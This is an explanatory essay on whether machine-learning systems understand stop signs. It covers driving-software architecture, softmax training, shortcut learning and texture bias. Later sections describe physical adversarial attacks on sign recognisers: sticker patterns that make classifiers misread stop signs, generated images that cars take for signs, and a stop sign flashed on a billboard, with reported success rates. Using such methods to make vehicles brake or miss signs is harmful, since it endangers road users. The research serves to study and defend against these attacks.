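# Correlation and understanding in machine learning: responding to a stop sign without grasping its meaning

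## How a car recognises a stop sign, and what a driver knows about one

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples of a task instead of writing out the rules. Most machine learning now relies on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets. A network fitted to enough labelled photographs can pick out a stop sign about as reliably as a person can. It has learned a correlation, which is a statistical association between features of an image and its label. The photographs and labels contain no information about what stopping is for.

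Philosophers have long distinguished responding to a sign from understanding what it means. The distinction also matters to engineers, because a system that responds correctly by relying on something irrelevant may respond wrongly when the surroundings change. Road signs are a good test case because they are among the simplest objects that carry meaning, and researchers have compared how well machines and people read them since 2011.

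Traffic-sign recognition software finds road signs in camera images and assigns each a type. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. An automated driving system, by contrast, is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving within set conditions, without a human driver.

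### One sign, from camera to brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 30 miles an hour, with a stop sign on the right. In the older, modular design, engineers divide driving among separate programs, each passing its output to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the usual order as sensing, mapping and localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control.

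The camera produces a grid of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. A detector, usually a neural network, searches this grid and outputs a box around anything that resembles a sign. Some detectors find and classify the sign in a single pass, which is fast. Others first pick out likely regions and then examine each one, which tends to be more accurate. When classification is a separate step, the software cuts out the box, scales it to a standard size and passes it to a classifier, a second network that outputs the type of sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) treats this routine as standard for road signs.

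A single frame is weak evidence because glare or a passing van can obscure the sign. Tracking software therefore links the boxes from successive frames, but it typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after last detecting it. In commercial systems, however, Wang and colleagues found that the software stores a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed it, however long that takes.

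Many automated driving systems also carry a detailed map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company's account of its own engineering, describes the map as an additional input alongside the sensors. The map helps in poor visibility and leaves more computing power for anything new on the road, such as a temporary stop sign.

The planner now has a sign type, a position, a map of the junction and a forecast of where other road users are heading. It uses these to compute a path that ends with the car stopped. At a gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes about four and a half seconds and 30 metres, so the car must start braking at least that far from the stopping point. The control software turns the planned path into brake commands.

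The recognition network supplies only the sign's type and location. Engineers built the planner to brake in response to the label "stop". If they had connected that label to the horn instead, the network would have recognised stop signs just as well.

### Networks that learn the driving itself

An end-to-end driving network omits that hand-built step. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network, trained at the chip company Nvidia, that converts raw pixels from one front-facing camera into steering commands. Its only training signal was a human driver's steering angle. It learned to detect useful road features without anyone labelling them. The version described in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) has no sharp boundary between the layers that extract features and the layers that steer.

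That network's only output was the curvature of the car's path, so it could not stop the car. Later networks also control speed. Their training commonly has two phases, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to predict what human drivers did, and it comes to slow down at red octagons because the drivers did. In the second, reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, largely in simulation, and a numerical reward favours those that are safe, smooth and legal. The network learns from the drivers how scenes correlate with actions, and it can do so without ever using the label "stop sign". This makes it harder to find out what it has learned about stop signs.

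The term "end-to-end" has become loose. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any system that engineers optimise as a whole for the final driving action, even if its intermediate steps represent objects and map elements explicitly. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov makes the same point in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

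The self-driving designs on the road in 2026 differ mainly in how much of their processing can be inspected. Tesla's is at the least inspectable end. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, from 2024, replaced the earlier rule-based code with a single network that turns camera images into control commands, and that Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.

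Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. A fast component combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to identify objects and their properties. A slower component, a vision-language model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. It handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third component uses the output of both to generate the car's path. Engineers train the whole system end to end but keep the explicit objects so that they can check them. A separate validation layer then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

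Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Understanding AI suspects that the differences between Waymo and its rivals are smaller than either side admits. Nvidia's design runs a learned driver alongside a classical program and switches to the classical program when confidence drops. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, but the first cars will only start collecting data, in Madrid, in 2027 (Lambert, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, 2026).

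### What training on labelled images optimises

The sign classifier is the simplest of these networks, and its training shows most clearly how a network learns to recognise a stop sign. People first label each image in a large set with the type of sign it shows. The network takes in an image and outputs one score for each type on its list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

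Take a network with three types and an image for which it outputs the scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Type | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Speed limit | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Yield | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

A second formula, the cross-entropy loss, measures how badly the network did. When each image has one correct label, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. If the correct label is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. If it is "yield", the same scores give a loss of 2.41.

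Training lowers the loss. For each weight, the procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This pushes each score in proportion to the gap between its probability and the correct value, which is 1 for "stop" and 0 for the other signs. The gaps are 0.33 upward for "stop", 0.24 downward for "speed limit" and 0.09 downward for "yield". If the score for "stop" rises to 3 while the others stay the same, its probability becomes 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The procedure repeats this over many thousands of images.

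The loss depends only on the scores and on which entry in the list is correct, so it includes nothing about junctions or cross traffic. The word "stop" is there for the engineers' convenience, and training would arrive at the same weights if they renamed the three types A, B and C. The formula also doesn't specify which features of the image should raise the score. The classifier may use the octagonal outline, the red, the four letters, or a coincidental pattern in how the photographs were taken or collected, which researchers call a shortcut. Because softmax outputs always add up to 1, a classifier without an entry for "none of these" will assign a sign type even to a picture of a pizza.

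### The German benchmark

Fitting of this kind works extremely well for classifying signs. The classic demonstration is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a competition whose final took place at a conference in 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who describe it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012), built the dataset from about ten hours of daytime video from German roads. They cut out 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes and put all images of any one physical sign in either the training data or the test data, so that no program was tested on a sign it had been trained on.

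They also tested people. Thirty-two volunteers classified images in batches of 400 and averaged 98.84% correct. Eight people then competed on a smaller set, and the best of them classified all 12,630 test images, getting 99.22% right. The winning entry reached 99.46% by pooling the outputs of several convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), the winning team's paper, reports this as 68 errors, about half as many as people made. A later network has raised the record on GTSRB's public leaderboard to 99.71%.

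The committee did win, but narrowly, and the best volunteer beat every other program in the final by a wide statistical margin. Stallkamp and colleagues add that the volunteers faced an unfamiliar set-up, with clipped and often blurred images that did not reflect real traffic. More than 70% of the best volunteer's mistakes were on speed limit signs, mostly at resolutions too low to read the digits. The committee did better on those signs, but on signs with a unique shape it scored 99.22% while people scored 100%. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, so overexposed that its yellow centre had nearly vanished. Graffiti and reflections caused a few more errors, though people read all of these signs easily.

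The scoring treated every error alike, so mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign was penalised no more than mistaking one speed limit for another. That is reasonable in a test of classification, but it meant that the volunteers were competing at the network's task, and most of what they knew about stop signs could not improve their scores.

### What a competent driver knows

Here is what that knowledge includes. The details follow the usual American rules, and other countries vary them a little.

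1. Where to stop. The place is the painted line, or failing that the near side of the crosswalk, or failing both the last point from which the driver can see the crossing traffic. It is seldom level with the sign.
2. Whom to let pass. Pedestrians in the crosswalk go first, and so does any vehicle already in the junction or close enough to be a danger. Where all roads have stop signs, the first to arrive is the first to leave.
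3. When to go again. A stop sign never turns green. The driver leaves when the way is clear, though the sign looks just as it did before.
4. Why the rule exists. It keeps vehicles and people on crossing paths from hitting each other. A driver who knows this also knows what to do when a parked van blocks the view from the line: creep forward and look again.
5. That a defaced sign still binds, as long as an attentive driver can read it. Eykholt and colleagues show a real stop sign with graffiti on it and remark that most people would find nothing suspicious there.
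6. That a stop sign on a billboard or a passing truck does not bind. No authority put it there to govern this junction. (A billboard of this sort has stopped at least one car.) The folding stop sign on the side of a school bus does bind, so "ignore signs on vehicles" is not the rule either.
7. That a police officer can overrule it. If an officer waves the car through, the driver goes.

An automated car can produce much of this behaviour by using different components for different tasks. The map can supply the place to stop, the planner can work out the order in which vehicles go, and Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret an officer's hand signals. If a car got all seven right everywhere it had been tried, would any part of it have grasped what a stop sign means, or would it only have learned increasingly detailed correlations?

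## How correlation can lead a network to the wrong feature

A network can also fail to grasp what a stop sign means in a simpler way, by learning a correlation with something other than the sign. Two things are correlated when knowing about one changes the probability of the other. An image feature is correlated with the label "stop" if stop signs are more or less common among images with that feature than among images in general, whatever the reason. Junctions are correlated with stop signs because road authorities put the signs there. A smear on the lens could also be correlated with them if the only car with a dirty camera happened to drive on streets that have stop signs.

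### Shortcuts, memorisation and random error

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but relies on a feature other than the intended one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of the idea, and it gives a toy example in which a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When position was no longer correlated with shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position.

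Changing the arrangement is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the system is used. Mathematically, the joint probability distribution of images and labels has changed.

A network that has memorised its training images gets new images from the same source wrong, so an ordinary test exposes the fault. A network that relies on a shortcut passes that test and fails only when the source changes. Its errors cluster in images where the substitute feature is missing or misleading, whereas random errors, such as those caused by glare or a mistaken label, are scattered across images of every kind. Adding more images from the same source does not remove the errors caused by the shortcut.

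The German benchmark split its images by physical sign, which guarded against memorisation, but the training and test images came from the same German roads. A shortcut that worked on those roads would have raised the test score too, so researchers could not have detected it from the score.

### An octagon and a junction

Suppose half the training images contain a stop sign and a network can use only two features: whether an octagon is visible and whether a junction is in the background. The octagon feature matches the label in 90% of images, because branches hide some signs and a few other objects look octagonal. The junction feature matches it in 95%. Given the label, the two features are independent.

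The correct weight for each feature is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label. The odds are 9 to 1 for the octagon and 19 to 1 for the junction, so their weights are 2.20 and 2.94. A feature adds its weight to the total when present and subtracts it when absent. The probability of a stop sign is 1/(1 + e^−total), which is the softmax formula for two types.

| Octagon | Junction | Total log-odds | Probability of a stop sign | Share of training images |
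|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5.1 | 0.99 | 43% |
| Yes | No | −0.7 | 0.32 | 7% |
| No | Yes | 0.7 | 0.68 | 7% |
| No | No | −5.1 | 0.01 | 43% |

Counting images confirms the surprising result in the second row. Suppose half of 2,000 images contain a stop sign. Among the 1,000 with a sign, 900 show the octagon, and 5% of those, or 45, lack a junction. Among the 1,000 without a sign, 100 show something octagonal, and 95% of those, or 95, lack a junction. Of the 140 images with an octagon but no junction, 45, or 32%, therefore contain a real stop sign.

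The most accurate rule uses the background alone and is right 95% of the time, so the junction determines the answer whenever the two features disagree. Taking the octagon into account improves the probabilities, lowering the average cross-entropy loss from 0.20 to 0.12, but doesn't change any of the answers.

If the car moves to a region where junctions and stop signs are no longer correlated, the accuracy of the background rule drops to 50%. A rule using only the octagon would still be 90% accurate, although it was the less accurate rule throughout training. The network gives the octagon some weight, but never enough to change its answer.

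The training worked correctly here, because the network found the best rule for its data. More pictures of the same roads would only confirm that rule. To learn a different one, the network would need pictures in which octagons and junctions more often appear without each other.

### Why training favours simple features

In that example the junction was the more accurate feature. Training can also settle on a less accurate feature if it is easier to learn, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists background textures, colour casts and watermarks as typical features that networks use while ignoring more complex ones relevant to the task. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the cross-entropy loss, which leaves little to learn once a simple predictor works.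 They also attribute it partly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples and tends to find simple functions.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this happens in one precisely defined case. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The correct label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or, or XOR. Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the inputs. The remaining numbers are noise. A two-layer network trains on a fresh batch of inputs at every step.

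The network learns the shortcut even though only the XOR rule is always right. The theorem applies when exceptions are very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the lists get longer. Training runs for about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. After this training, with probability approaching 1, the network's accuracy is close to 100% on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and close to 0% on the exceptions.

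The proof tracks how fast the weights for each feature grow. Both sets of weights grow in proportion to their current size, but the shortcut's weights also get an additional push at each step, about √d times larger than XOR's, so they take the lead almost immediately. Once the shortcut has brought the network's probabilities close to the correct values for nearly every input, the loss barely pushes the weights towards XOR, and the remaining inputs are too few to make up for it.

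The outcome can change when there are more exceptions. In simulations with lists of 100 numbers, the network kept the shortcut but eventually learned XOR too, in a separate group of neurons. For a simplified version with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive that XOR grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the shortcut is in place, where λ is the fraction of inputs that are exceptions. This rate is 0.28 when 5% of inputs are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR takes roughly three times as long to overtake the shortcut at 1%.

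These networks are small and their data is artificial. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the same process in standard image networks. They planted shortcuts in photographs, such as a digit in the corner that matched the label, or a background that matched the type of bird. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and varied which blocks learned from clean images and which from the altered ones. When 127 of every 128 training images contained the shortcut, the error of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, rose from 2.1% to 18.2% on clean bird pictures.

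The added error came from more than one block. Early and middle blocks mostly picked up the planted feature, while later blocks lost the ability to use features that would have worked on clean images. The last block contributed most to this loss. When only that block learned from clean images, about 67% to 88% of the added error disappeared, depending on the network and dataset. So the earlier blocks still carried much of the useful information, but the last block gave it too little weight, much as the octagon had too little weight compared with the junction.

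That suggests the network could be repaired with little computation by retraining its last layer on a balanced set of images. Delzer and Bender compared this with other correction methods and found that many of the methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut, which people rarely have. The method that worked most consistently generates altered copies of the training images to break the correlation. When few images broke the correlation, the researchers could not reliably choose between versions of a method, because the images set aside for that choice included too few exceptions.

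### Textures, backgrounds and borders

Until the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that image networks recognise objects by assembling edges into shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made the images with software that transfers the style of one picture to another, and showed 1,280 of them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, and those of the network ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time.

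Texture was nearly enough to classify ImageNet images. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. The researchers then repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on the repainted images, ResNet-50, with its architecture unchanged, classified images by shape 81% of the time and coped better with most kinds of image distortion.

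*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the "texture" part. It points out that the borrowed texture also filled the background, which favoured texture in networks that pool evidence from the whole picture. The human volunteers, meanwhile, answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time, either smoothing away texture or cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys local shape. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained after each change.

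| | Texture removed | Local shape removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 76% |

On this evidence, the older networks depended mainly on small pieces of outline. Better training removed much of that dependence without a new architecture, and CLIP came very close to matching people.

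Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also criticise the conflict images. Their 88 volunteers often disagreed about which texture an image showed. The score is also a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. These problems affect more recent claims of progress in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which report that new training methods move networks towards shape and rely on conflict images to measure it. The 2018 experiment is stronger as evidence that the training data can determine which feature a network uses than as a measurement of any built-in bias towards texture.

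There is less doubt about how to measure a network's reliance on backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained on pictures without the object still chose the right one of nine categories 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others.

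Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, compared 32 networks and found that the more powerful ones extracted more information from backgrounds. These networks were also more accurate when the background was removed or replaced. A network can therefore use a background without depending on it, much as a driver expects stop signs at junctions but still recognises one on an open road.

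A network can be highly confident based on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person, which Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call overinterpretation in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly blanked out the pixels that contributed least to a trained network's answer, until only 5% of each small photograph was left. People choosing from ten categories named the object correctly 19% of the time, while a network called ResNet-18 scored 94.8%, almost the same as on whole images. On ImageNet pictures, another network, Inception v3, needed on average only 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. These pixels were concentrated along the borders, and in a picture of a street sign they lay in the sky.

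Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the 5% remnants, and these networks scored about 95% on remnants of new images. The researchers conclude that the patterns are real statistical regularities in the data. But the first network selected the pixels after processing the whole picture, so their arrangement may encode its answer, which the new networks may have learned to decode. Even if some pixels are sufficient for a classification, a network may not depend on them when it has the whole image. Hiding random pixels during training helped somewhat. ResNet-18 then needed more of each image, and its accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 75% to 80%, while its accuracy on clean ones fell by one percentage point.

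None of these experiments involved a commercial sign classifier. Testing one for shortcuts requires images in which only one thing changes at a time, and ordinary road video seldom provides them. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) instead offers 105,500 computer-generated images covering 211 types of German sign. Researchers can adjust conditions such as lighting when generating the images and measure how the classifier responds.

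### Whether a predictive feature can be wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that features people can't see can be useful for classification, whereas much of this work treats them as defects. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it but a person would still read it correctly. The researchers altered pictures of dogs, for example, so slightly that people saw no difference but a network classified them as cats. They labelled these pictures "cat" and trained a new network on a collection of such apparent mistakes. The new network recognised ordinary cats far more often than chance, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about cats.

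The philosopher Cameron Buckner considered the result in 2020 and asked what these patterns are. They could be regularities in the world that people don't see, which might be worth studying scientifically, or they could be artefacts of how networks process images.

The objection holds against anyone who assumes that an unfamiliar feature is a wrong one. Human vision is a poor standard for many tasks. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images rely heavily on texture and those trained on medical images rely heavily on colour. This makes sense, since a field seen from above, for example, has a characteristic texture but no characteristic outline. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They also describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. The smell was a reliable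 cue, and the rats had no reason to prefer another. It was the wrong feature only for the experimenters, who wanted to learn about colour vision.

But the objection establishes only that a feature predicts the label in data like the training data. The junction did that too, and better than the octagon. A feature is wrong for the car's task if its correlation with the label doesn't hold everywhere people intend to use the car. This standard depends on a purpose, since someone has to specify where the car will drive. Once they have, whether junctions there correlate with stop signs is a fact about the roads and doesn't depend on human habits of seeing.

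The octagon does well by this standard because authorities deliberately make stop signs octagonal so that drivers can recognise them, and they do the same in the next town. Nobody maintains the link between stop signs and junctions in that way. A pattern that people can't see could be reliable or unreliable, depending on what produces it. It might be a better cue than the outline if it came from the reflective coating on every genuine sign, but it would vanish with the next model of camera if it came from the image compression in one fleet's cameras. People can't distinguish these cases by measuring accuracy on the original data or by looking at the images. They have to find out what produces the pattern, or test the network on images that have either the coating or the compression but not both.

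Even the octagon is only partly the right feature. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard has the same shape, colour and letters as a real one, so a network that used exactly the features people use to recognise a stop sign could still brake for the picture.

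## What errors on altered and misplaced signs show

Critics who doubt that machines understand often point to their mistakes, and some of the best-known involve stop signs. In several experiments, researchers altered a real sign until a network misread it, though people could still read it easily. In other experiments, and in at least one unplanned case, a car responded to a sign that did not exist or did not apply. These errors arise at different points between the camera and the brakes, so they don't all support the same conclusion.

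### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues built two sign classifiers. They trained one on 17 common types of American sign, and it classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the other on the German benchmark, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it scored 95.7%. They then used a computer search, with full access to the classifier's weights, to find a pattern of black and white stickers that would make it classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45". They put the stickers on a real stop sign, which a person would see as a vandalised stop sign.

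The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The American classifier gave the intended wrong answer for all 15 images, though it classified unaltered signs correctly in every test. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it gave the wrong answer in 84.8% of the frames they tested. The second classifier, with its own set of stickers, did so in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the frames.

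The American classifier was often far from certain. Its probability for "speed limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79% in the laboratory, and when it was 37%, the probability for "stop" was still 31%. In such images the stickers had changed the most probable answer without removing the evidence for the right one. Another design, which imitated graffiti lettering, worked in only 10 of the 15 images.

The researchers had cropped every image by hand to little more than the sign before classifying it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that a car first has to find the sign in a wide view of the road. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

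Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Cropping and resizing make a sign look much the same from every distance, so the experiment tested the stickers under less variation than it appeared to. The classifiers also worked with images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where changing a few pixels can matter a great deal. A detector uses more pixels, and the box it draws around a sign is slightly off in a different way in each frame, which may disrupt the stickers' pattern.

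Another, simpler explanation is that the stickers were designed for other networks. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune, and Eykholt and colleagues later reported fooling one with an improved version of their method. Eykholt and colleagues also repeated their original test with rougher, partly random cropping. The two classifiers then gave the attackers' intended answer less often, in 70% and 60% of cases, but still misread the sign in 90% and 100%.

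### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether such alterations work on cars that people can buy. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, including the sticker method, and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the patterns for two publicly available detectors and checked whether the cars also missed the signs. They ran each test three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. They counted an alteration as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to know about it.

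Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three methods and two detectors, gave 30 combinations. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The alterations had no effect in any run of 28 combinations. In the other two, they hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested their patterns on other research models.

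Three runs in good light are a small test, and a car moving at 5 mph has a long time to detect a sign. Still, the gap is large, and Wang and colleagues think memory may explain much of it. To test this, they held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there.

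However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it detected every altered sign, and the only car that missed any does have memory.

### Hiding a sign and inventing one

A car that remembers signs needs only one detection to store a sign. This makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car, because the alteration has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. It also makes it easier to get the car to respond to a sign that isn't there, because the false detection has to happen only once.

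If there are m such moments and the alteration works with probability p at each, independently of the others, the chance that it hides a sign for the whole approach is p^m. The chance that it makes the system detect a nonexistent sign at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The table compares an alteration that has a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each moment with one that has a 10% chance of causing a false detection at each moment.

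| Moments | Sign stays hidden (90% at each moment) | Car stores an invented sign (10% at each moment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues plot the results for two to five moments because the cars with memory stored a sign within a second, and a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds. A car that needed only a tenth of a second to store a sign would have 20 moments in two seconds.

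The same glare or viewing angle affects neighbouring frames, so real frames aren't independent, and the true chances are closer to those for a single frame. If every frame succeeded or failed together, memory would make no difference.

A car's memory greatly reduces an attack's success when that success varies with distance. When Wang and colleagues tried the sticker method on a detector it was designed for, it hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but they calculated a rate of only 6.6% for a car with memory. For another method, used on detectors it was not designed for, they estimated success rates of 12% for the version that hides signs and 64% for the version that invents them.

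In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that detectors classify as road signs but most people would take for a logo or street art. In outdoor tests with varied light, distances and angles, research detectors classified the pictures as signs 83.3% of the time on average. The rate for the stop-sign version was lower at night, at 48%.

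The researchers also drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed the invented sign in 97% of runs. One showed a speed limit of 5 km/h and the other a children's crossing. The researchers tested the invented stop sign only in a driving simulator, where the car stopped in all ten runs. Pictures made with earlier methods never stopped it, which the researchers attributed mainly to the detector recognising them only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

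When Ma and colleagues asked 121 volunteers whether an image contained a real stop sign, 90% said yes to a genuine sign but only 21% said yes to the new picture. Lettering seems to account for much of the difference. When pictures from an earlier method included the word STOP, 68% of the volunteers took them for real signs, compared with 26% when the word was missing.

In a further test, the researchers generated stop signs with one feature missing. Without the word STOP, people recognised 19% of the images and a detector recognised 82%. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. Losing the word lowered people's recognition the most, while losing the shape lowered the detector's the most. These figures probably understate how much detectors use lettering on ordinary signs, because the generator had adjusted every image to trigger a detector. The detector still seems to have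 used different cues from people. As with the predictive but unfamiliar features discussed earlier, that doesn't by itself make the cues wrong.

### The stop sign on the billboard

In April 2021 a driver named Andy Weedman reported that his Tesla Model 3, with Autopilot driver assistance on, kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard that reminded people to stop for school buses and showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. In a video he posted, the car slows from 35 mph to a complete stop in the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) produced the same error on purpose by inserting a stop sign for a split second into an advertisement on a digital billboard.

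Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* notes that it was impressive for the car to recognize a stop sign on an unlit billboard. Almost no human driver, though, would have mistaken it for a real one. The obvious fix is to train the software to ignore signs on billboards, but the article adds that it might then also ignore a real sign in front of one.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the case widely known among researchers. *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023) lists it among "failures of understanding" because the car recognised a stop sign but not its context. In Mitchell's view, people have internal models of the world that reflect what causes events, and use them to plan and to imagine what would have happened otherwise. To her, current AI systems seem to lack models this rich.

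She treats understanding as a matter of degree. In Huckins's (2024) interview with her, *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert*, she placed the language model GPT-4 somewhere between no understanding and the human level. She also said a system that predicts protein structures from complex statistical associations might have a different and perhaps better kind of understanding than ours. But she thought people would sometimes want driving systems to work more like us.

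### From an error to a lack of understanding

Many people draw a stronger conclusion from the billboard than Mitchell does. Their argument goes like this:

1. The car braked for a picture of a stop sign.
2. A driver who understood stop signs would not have braked there, because such a driver knows that a picture in an advertisement doesn't regulate traffic.
3. So the system controlling the car did not understand stop signs.

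The same argument applies to the misread sign with stickers. The conclusion follows from the premises, and video confirms the first, that the system made the error. The second, that understanding would have prevented the error, is much harder to defend because it has to hold whatever else went wrong. Otherwise, a driver who understood stop signs could have made the same mistake for some other reason.

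People sometimes make mistakes about things they understand well. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. Even people who have measured the lines still see one as longer. Wallpaper with a repeating pattern can also make people misjudge how far away a wall is, because their two eyes line up on different repeats. People can make this error and still understand what distance is. Software is prone to a similar error. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black and white stripes can lead a vehicle or robot to misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

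Illusions therefore defeat the argument from the stickers. A driver who somehow saw a speed limit sign at the junction would also drive on, and would still know what stop signs mean. The experiment shows that recognition was fragile in those two classifiers. It couldn't have revealed anything about how they would use the label "stop", since their only output was a type of sign. (Whether such an output is a mistaken belief about the sign, or merely a wrong label, depends on whether anything inside the network represents the sign at all.)

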